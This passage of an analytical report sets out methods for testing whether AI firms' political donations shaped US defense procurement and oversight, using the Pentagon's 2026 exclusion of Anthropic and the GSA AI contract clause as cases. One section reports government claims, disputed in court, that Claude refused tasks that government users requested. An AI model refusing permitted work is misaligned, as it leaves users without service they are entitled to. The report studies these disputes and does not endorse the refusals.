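| Quality | Record each model's office-task score, commercial price and earlier security approvals; repeat the comparison among agencies with the same requirements |
| Sensitivity | Report how much better donors' products would have to suit departments to erase the gap; repeat without each firm |
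| Evidence of favoritism | A gap of at least 20 points, a probability below 0.05, and a gap of at least 10 points whichever firm is left out |
| Evidence against it | A 95% confidence interval entirely below 20 points, which would rule out strong favoritism only |
| Any other result | Inconclusive |
| If only one firm is a donor | Report a finding about that firm, not about donations |
| Later changes | Publish each one with its date and reason, and label the new analysis exploratory |

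## Investigating a single award or exclusion

The plan for 2027 could show whether donors tend to do better, but not why an agency chose or excluded one particular firm. Process tracing is a method for answering that question from records of how the decision was made. The investigator puts the events in order, lists every serious explanation, and asks how likely each document would be to exist if each explanation were true.

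The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in early 2026 is an unusually good case for this method. Lawsuits have made many internal documents public, and two courts have disagreed about the officials' motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that political donations were partly to blame for the break.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Suppose explanation A is that a gift led an appointee to steer an award, and explanation B is that the appointee ignored the gift. When the investigator finds a piece of evidence, E, the odds of A compared with B change as follows:

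odds after E = odds before E × P(E if A) / P(E if B)

If E is equally likely under both explanations, the odds stay the same, however damaging E looks.

A hoop test checks something that must be true if the explanation is correct, so failing it rules the explanation out. For example, if the gift influenced the appointee, he or she must have known about it, or expected it, before the decision. Passing this test proves little, because an appointee can know about a gift and ignore it. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were true, such as an email telling staff to choose the firm because its founder gave money. Few officials would write such an email, so failing to find one does little to weaken the explanation.

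The table shows how each test would change the belief of an investigator who starts out 20% sure that the gift mattered.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the gift mattered | Chance of it if not | Belief if the evidence exists | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: the appointee knew of the gift before deciding | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Smoking gun: an email gives the gift as the reason | 10% | 0.1% | 96% | 18% |

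These probabilities are guesses, so the investigator should write them down before reading the documents and check whether other reasonable guesses would change the conclusion. Several news reports about one leaked document should count as one piece of evidence.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains a real example of smoking-gun evidence. After President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with the company, "per POTUS" (the president). The instructions nearly prove that the department acted on his order rather than on its own view of the product, but they don't help explain why he gave the order.

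### Dates of the decisions and gifts

Most of the decision dates below come from the same order, in which Judge Rita Lin set out largely undisputed facts. *Big Tech Embraces Trump* (Claypool, 2026), a report for Public Citizen, describes the gifts by people connected to OpenAI.

| Date | Decisions and statements | Political gifts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | | OpenAI's Sam Altman announces $1 million for Trump's inaugural fund; Tools for Humanity, a start-up he co-founded, gives MAGA Inc. $5 million |
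| June and July 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic win agreements with $200 million ceilings | |
| July to December 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop all its limits on use | Greg and Anna Brockman give MAGA Inc. $25 million |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts | |
| Early 2026 | | Anthropic gives $20 million to Public First Action |
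| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause | |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses | |
| 27 February | Trump orders every agency to stop using Anthropic; Hegseth announces the supply chain risk label; Altman announces a deal for classified networks | |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two laws | |
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight other firms | |
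| May and June | | Amodei and five colleagues give $3.15 million to Public First's super PAC |

The Brockmans' gift passes two hoop tests. It was made no later than 22 December 2025, two months before OpenAI's deal for classified networks. Officials could have known about it, since Amodei mentioned Greg Brockman's donations in a memo on the day of that deal. The Brockmans' gift, like the couple's gifts to Leading the Future, came after OpenAI's first agreement, in June 2025. Altman's and Tools for Humanity's gifts came early enough to have influenced both agreements.

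The gifts from Amodei and his colleagues in May and June 2026 came too late to have caused the designation. Anthropic's own $20 million could have contributed to the decision only if officials knew about it before they acted, so an investigator would need the exact date it became public.

### Three explanations for the exclusion

Officials may have excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, because it criticised them in public, or because its leaders had not supported the president financially while OpenAI's had. Officials may have had more than one of these motives, so the investigator also has to ask what they would have done with only one.

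The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each piece of evidence would be if each explanation alone were true. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the negotiations for the Pentagon and wrote the memo that justified the designation.

| Evidence | Contract dispute | Punishment for speech | Political giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic won the same ceiling as OpenAI in 2025 | Likely | Likely | Less likely |
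| Officials acted the day after Amodei's public refusal | Likely | Likely | Less likely |
| Trump's order covered agencies with no military role | Less likely | Likely | Likely |
| Michael's memo treated hostile press statements as part of the risk | Less likely | Likely | Less likely |
| Michael wrote after the designation that a contract was "very close" | Likely, if the label was a bargaining tool | Possible | Less likely |

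### The dispute over contract terms

The order of events is good evidence that the contract dispute triggered the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms for defense users had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Under those terms, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the $200 million agreement. In fall 2025, officials asked the company to accept all lawful uses. It dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, and the Pentagon acted only after Amodei's final refusal.

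Officials had some reason to worry about relying on the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court noted Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped its model, Claude, from doing what government users asked. Michael also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company cannot expect both to become embedded in military systems and to keep a "private veto" over lawful operations.

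Lin found these incidents less significant. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the military operation.

The contract dispute explains the loss of Anthropic's contract better than it explains the scale of the government's response. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. Instead, Trump barred the company from every agency, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with it, including work unrelated to defense.

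The Pentagon gave security as its reason. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers argued instead that the company might hide flaws in future versions.

Two of the officials' actions also fit badly with a fear of sabotage. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic provide Claude without limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply goods the country needs. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

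Lin treated the email as evidence that the fear was not genuine. The email is hard to explain if Michael really believed that Anthropic might sabotage the military, but it would make sense if officials were using the label to pressure the company into accepting the clause. Warren's July letter to Hegseth also cites a news report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

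### Retaliation for speech

Amodei had argued for limits on military AI in a January essay and a 12 February newspaper interview. In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had increased because Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo is close to a smoking gun, because an official listed the company's public statements among the formal grounds for excluding it.

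Hegseth's 27 February post attacking Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" is weaker evidence, as is Trump's description of the company as "radical left" and "woke". Officials angry only about the contract might have used the same insults.

The timing does not show whether officials were reacting to Amodei's speech or to the contract dispute, because he refused the clause and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same statement. It would help to see how officials treated a firm that accepted the clause and then criticised the Pentagon. The nearest comparison is with OpenAI and Google, which still won agreements in May after some of their employees filed court briefs supporting Anthropic. But the employees were speaking for themselves, so this is only slight evidence that officials did not punish speech.

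### Reward or punishment for political giving

The clearest public statement linking donations to the dispute is a memo Amodei sent to his staff on 27 February. The Daily Beast quotes him as writing that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump", while OpenAI and Brockman had "donated a lot". He gave other reasons, including Anthropic's support for AI regulation and its refusal to praise Trump. After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", according to Fortune (2026).

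The memo is weak evidence about what officials were thinking. Amodei described no conversation in which an official mentioned donations, and he had a reason to blame a rival's gifts, so he might well have written the same thing even if the gifts had not mattered. The memo became public on 4 March, the day after the designation, and Lin found no sign that officials knew about it when they made their decision. Trump's denial is just as weak. In January 2025 he said of the technology executives at his inauguration, "They're not going to get anything from me," but he could have said this whether or not it was true.

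Awards have not gone only to donors. Anthropic won an award with the same ceiling as OpenAI's in July 2025, six months after Altman's gift to the inaugural fund. Of the eight firms that signed agreements in May 2026, five (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Amazon) were among the million-dollar inaugural donors that Claypool names, either as companies or through their leaders. Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection were not, although Microsoft was on the White House's list of ballroom donors. Even a perfect match between gifts and agreements could occur by chance one time in nine.

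OpenAI's deal is the best reason not to settle on an explanation yet. *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Altman announced an agreement late on 27 February and said it reflected OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. These principles resemble the two limits that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had seemingly agreed to the terms that Anthropic rejected.

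The signed contract could show which account is closer to the truth. If it only repeats existing law, the Pentagon got the clause it wanted, and the contract dispute explains why the two firms fared differently. If it gives OpenAI a firm ban that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic, the contract explanation fails a hoop test. That still would not prove the gifts mattered, because officials might have trusted OpenAI's technical safeguards more or resented Anthropic's public criticism.

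The evidence best fits a contract dispute that officials escalated partly because Anthropic had criticised them in public. The Brockmans' gift may have made officials more willing to compromise with OpenAI, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Two rulings on separate designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so two courts reviewed the case. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under Section 3252, a law on military purchasing, were all unlawful retaliation for speech. She also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system.

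Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor in the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, and Lin found that it had not proved this. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

The other case, No. 26-1049, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and concerned only the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that a supplier can pose this risk without a bad motive. It also ruled that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless,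 because Anthropic had since been able to challenge the decision.

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. It reasoned that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had given it work anyway. It also noted that officials kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay and acted only when he refused the clause. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this reasoning at length.

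Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 act as covering deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of restrictions that the government dislikes. Because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion, she did not decide whether it was retaliation.

The rulings are partly compatible. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. It also did not have to explain Trump's government-wide ban or Hegseth's order to contractors, the measures that a contract dispute explains least well. But the courts disagree about motive. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the years when Anthropic spoke out without punishment, while Lin gave more weight to the public quarrel just before the ban and to what officials wrote about it.

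Neither court's analysis of retaliation discusses donations, so neither ruling is evidence for or against the claim that gifts influenced the outcome.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Until a court decides otherwise, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the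 2018 act, but the government-wide ban is no longer in force.

### When the channel is retired officials

A firm can also seek influence through retired officials, without making any political gift. In 2026 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, investigated such a case involving Rhombus Power, which sells AI to the military.

FEC filings are little use in such a case, so the investigator would compare the date a retired official joined the firm with the official's later contacts at the Pentagon and with the firm's contract actions. One hoop test is whether the official, or someone acting on the official's advice, reached a person who could affect the award.

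The innocent explanation is often strong, because a retired officer may know what the military needs and help the firm build a better product. It is less convincing if the buying office rejected the product before the firm hired the officer and accepted it afterwards without any improvement.

### Who can compel which records

The public record of the Anthropic case exists mainly because the company sued. Other investigators have different powers, and some of those powers are weaker for other transaction agreements.

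| Investigator | Records within reach | Main limits | Other transaction agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, in a bid protest | The agency's records of the purchase, often open only to lawyers under a protective order | Only an interested bidder can protest, usually within days; GAO presumes that officials act in good faith | GAO generally reviews only whether the agency could lawfully use such an agreement |
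| Courts | The official record of the decision, and sometimes sworn statements and other evidence | Someone with standing must sue; judges often defer on national security | Judges have disagreed about whether the Court of Federal Claims can hear protests over them |
| Inspectors general | Their agency's files, and company documents by subpoena | The president can remove them; the Defense Secretary can block some inquiries on security grounds | Their powers still apply |
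| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony from officials and companies, by subpoena | The majority party usually controls subpoenas, and enforcement is slow | Their powers still apply |
| Freedom of Information Act requesters | Agency records | Exemptions cover classified material, trade secrets and internal deliberations | The Pentagon can withhold some company submissions for five years |

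GAO's role is limited, but in 2018 it upheld Oracle's protest against a Pentagon agreement with the cloud company REAN Cloud because the Pentagon had moved from a prototype to a production agreement without meeting the legal conditions. A rival could raise a similar objection if the Pentagon turned an AI prototype into a much larger purchase. But such a protest concerns the agency's legal authority, so it may produce no evidence about political motives.

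Congress can also ask GAO for an audit, even if no one has filed a protest. Defense prototype agreements above $5 million must let GAO examine the company's records, unless an exception applies or officials waive the requirement.

A lawsuit often begins with the record that the agency itself compiles. In Anthropic's case, Michael's four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale. Lin could also consider sworn statements and later emails because the company had made constitutional claims. Without those claims, she would not have seen Michael's email of 4 March.

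Evidence about gifts would be harder to obtain. An official who mentioned a donation might have done so in a call or a private message, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest advisers or a company's own files. A congressional committee could subpoena messages between the White House, the Pentagon and OpenAI from the last week of February. The Pentagon's inspector general could seek the department's messages and OpenAI's documents, but President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, and a successor may fear the same.

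A comparison of contract terms would be easier to obtain. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight firms narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic in February, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May. As a single senator, she cannot compel answers.

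## Testing for influence on oversight

A firm can profit from lax oversight as well as from a contract. An agency might drop a planned rule, skip an inspection, grant a waiver, weaken a contract clause or shrink the office that tests products. Investigators can look up the date and price of a contract award, but they need other measures when a rule was never written, because there is no record of it.

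### Measures of oversight and their faults

| Measure | What influence might look like | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement rates | Officials penalise donors less often than other firms for similar conduct | Officials may never look for donors' faults |
| Changes between a draft and the final rule | The text moves towards what donors requested | Other groups may have requested the same change |
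| Text shared with company submissions | The rule repeats a company's wording | Both may have taken it from an older document |
| Officials' meeting records | Officials meet donors more often | Many calls and meetings leave no public record |
| Staff moves | Officials go easy on a past or future employer | Agencies also hire from industry to gain expertise |
| Votes on AI bills | Legislators who received AI money vote as the donors wish | Most bills never reach a vote |

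The share of discovered faults that an agency penalises can hide favouritism towards political donors if the agency inspects their AI systems less often. Suppose donors' systems have 20 serious faults in total, and so do other suppliers' systems. The agency inspects half of the other suppliers' systems, finds 10 faults and penalises 5. It inspects a tenth of the donors' systems, finds 2 faults and penalises 1. It has penalised half of the faults it found in each group, but 25% of all the other suppliers' faults and only 5% of the donors'. An investigator can avoid this problem by starting with faults that outsiders such as security researchers or GAO discovered, and checking what the agency did about each one.

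Enforcement can also stop for everyone, as it did when the FEC lost its quorum. A comparison of donors with other firms would then show no difference, even if donors had more to gain. Cuts to testing raise the same problem. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half. The office tests many kinds of weapons, so the cut is weak evidence of influence by AI firms. Knowing whether the tests it dropped mostly concerned donors' products would be more informative.

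When an official used to work for a company they now oversee, the most useful comparison is between how they treat that company and how they treat its rivals. An official who is lenient with all of them may simply favor light regulation.

Votes on bills leave out much of what Congress does. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. A bill that a committee chair drops produces no votes to compare. Near-unanimous votes are also of little use for comparing members by who funded them. In July 2025, for example, senators voted 99–1 to remove a limit on state AI laws from a budget bill.

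### A GSA contract clause from draft to final text

GSA's AI contract clause, 552.239-7001, is a good case for comparing a draft with the result, because the agency sought comments on two drafts in 2026. The first, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Anthropic had refused a similar term from the Pentagon a few days or weeks earlier.

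The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, sent a long list of objections in April. The table compares some of the requests in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) with what GSA did.

| Subject | March draft | The coalition's request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Cover only AI sold to the government as a product | Largely granted, but the final clause expressly covers AI document and productivity tools |
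| Refusals | The AI must not refuse tasks because of a supplier's "discretionary policies" | Allow refusals for legal, security and essential safety reasons | In June, GSA dropped the licence for any lawful purpose and limited use to the contract's scope |
| Foreign components | Banned | Consider who controls the model and where it runs | Replaced in June with a duty to "maximize" the use of US models |
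| Political neutrality | Suppliers must follow "Unbiased AI Principles" | Drop the requirement or use published standards | Mostly replaced with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards factual answers |
| Cost of removing a system after termination | Supplier pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Objected to unlimited liability | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Give notice and time to fix it | The government may suspend use at any time |
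| Formal rulemaking | Not required first | Complete it before using the clause | GSA issued the clause first and promised formal rulemaking later |

The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the June changes in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), which compares the two drafts. Will (2026) describes the final text in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft and issued the final clause in late September, effective 19 October. The agency does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so an investigator has to make one.

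Companies got much of what they wanted, but others asked for it too. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the "any lawful use" language. Several civil liberties groups also opposed it. One of them, EPIC (2026), said that GSA had substantially improved the draft by June, partly by removing this language. EPIC and its allies then asked GSA to remove the neutrality requirement. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to that requirement, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

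It is also unclear whether removing the "any lawful use" language weakened oversight. The change reduced the government's power over its suppliers, but it let suppliers keep limits on use that might protect the public. Under Carpenter's standard, an investigator would have to defend an account of the public interest before counting the change as a gain for industry.

The cap on removal costs is a more plausible example of industry influence because it mainly benefits suppliers. But the coalition reasonably argued that unlimited liability might deter good bidders, since a supplier has little control over how heavily an agency comes to rely on its system.

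The size of the change between a draft and the final text can overstate or understate a company's influence. An agency may publish a harsh draft because it expects to soften it later, or a company may persuade officials before they publish anything, in which case the two could be identical.

Provisions that affect firms differently deserve more attention, because a clause that applies equally to every supplier doesn't give a donor an advantage over its rivals. Under the final clause, for example, contractors need not pass foreign-control requirements on to the suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data. The exemption doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the trained parameters. An investigator could check which companies asked for that distinction and whether they had made political donations.

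### Matching text to its source

Nvidia's external affairs chief wrote to GSA, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause requires contractors to pass its terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Software that looks for copied phrases could miss this similarity because the clause expresses the same idea in different words.

Such software can also lead an investigator to credit the wrong person. Will notes that the final definition of "government usage context" resembles a test proposed in July by the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman. The definition covers records that reveal how the government works or what it is doing in private. Tillipman may well have influenced it, but GSA had already used the phrase "government usage context" in its March draft. An investigator should count wording as borrowed only if it appears in no earlier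 draft.

Summaries of the drafts can misstate what changed, so it is safer to compare the drafts themselves. Crowell & Moring lists the supplier's right to keep ownership of its base models as a June change, but the March draft already included it. The June draft did add protection for suppliers' existing data.

### Interviews and comment letters

In an early study of AI firms' influence, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen said companies influence which issues policymakers consider, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

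The interviews are useful for identifying where influence might occur, but they record the beliefs of a small group of people and don't show what changed a decision. They also predate the surge in political spending for the 2026 elections.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the information channel in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed federal AI rules and requests for information, and used language models to extract each comment's cited sources. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as company comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. If companies were using their technical knowledge to overwhelm officials, one might expect their comments to contain the most evidence.

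Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone allow this kind of capture. That is a fair conclusion, but a narrow one:

- They did not test whether the comments changed any rules.
- They included only cases in which the agency later responded, for example with guidance or a report. This leaves out proposals that an agency simply abandoned, which is one of the outcomes that industry might want most.
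- Companies can also leave the evidence to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did.

An agency's reply to a comment does not prove influence either. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules from legal challenge. The evidence on comments is mixed, however, because Tran and colleagues also review research that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

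### When companies supply expertise

Officials may follow a company's advice because the company knows something they don't. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper on technology regulation, accepts that policymakers need outside expertise but warns that the dominant companies supplying it have interests of their own.

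The coalition's letter to GSA showed both expertise and self-interest. The coalition explained that a contractor who uses another company's model over the internet may not know when the developer updates it, and so cannot give the government 30 days' notice. It also warned that a ban on refusals might force suppliers to remove safeguards against helping people build weapons. An independent engineer could check both points. But the coalition also asked GSA to delete the duty to report security incidents, arguing that other rules already covered it. GSA could accept the facts in the letter without granting every request.

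Expertise is a less convincing explanation if officials reject an argument from one company and later accept it from a donor without new evidence. It is more convincing if independent specialists had given the same advice.

### Access to members of Congress

The best evidence that donations improve access comes from a randomised experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, who lived in the district and had donated to political campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that the visitors were constituents. Because all the visitors were donors, the two groups of offices differed only in what they knew.

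Senior officials met with the visitors three to four times as often when their office knew the visitors were donors. The member of Congress or chief of staff did so in 12.5% of cases, compared with 2.4% when the office did not know. These percentages are based on about a dozen meetings, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the visitors' wealth, politics or expertise explains the difference.

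In a second experiment, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). The two results are compatible because the law requires officials to answer records requests, while members of Congress can choose whom they meet.

Neither experiment measured whether access changed a decision. A member of Congress might meet donors to keep them giving and then vote as planned. Suppose a meeting with the member or chief of staff changed the member's position one time in 20. Telling an office about the donations made such a meeting about 10 percentage points more likely, so it would change the position of about 0.5% of members. That is about one member in a sample of 191, far too few to detect.

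Access matters because a firm usually has to reach an official before it can persuade one. If an AI executive met the officials who were drafting a safety rule, the investigator should compare the last draft before the meeting with the first one after it, and find out who else had asked for the changes.

### AI companies that want different rules

POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

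Counts of lobbying spending do not all agree. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million that quarter, which would leave almost $3 million for Nvidia. Anthropic could have spent more than that only if OpenAI spent no more than about $200,000. The two counts probably follow different rules, perhaps for fees paid to outside lobbying firms, so an investigator should not combine them.

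These totals don't show what the companies wanted. Anthropic funds Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards, while Leading the Future wants lighter regulation. POGO notes that some AI companies favor more oversight, even though it quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Treating all AI money as pressure in one direction could hide real influence. Suppose money from Leading the Future makes its recipients 10 percentage points less likely to vote for a safety bill, and money from Public First makes its recipients 10 points more likely. If the groups fund equal numbers of legislators, the average effect of AI money is zero, even though both groups changed votes.

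A company that asks for stricter rules may also be acting in its own interest, since a large firm can often afford compliance costs that would drive out a small one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper that argues against a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers to competition in recent decades. It adds that other industries threatened by AI, such as law, media and health care, could try to influence a regulator. An investigator therefore needs to record each company's position on each provision and who would bear the cost.

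After recording those positions, the investigator can compare how often officials grant requests from donors and from other firms. Requests that public-interest groups also support need separate treatment, as this hypothetical example shows.

| | Donors' requests granted | Other firms' requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| Also supported by public-interest groups | 10 of 12 (83%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Supported only by companies | 5 of 20 (25%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
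| All requests | 15 of 32 (47%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |

Within each category, officials treated donors and other firms alike. Donors appear to do better overall only because more of their requests had wider support. Even this comparison would be difficult for the GSA clause, because many companies made their requests through trade associations that represent both donors and non-donors.
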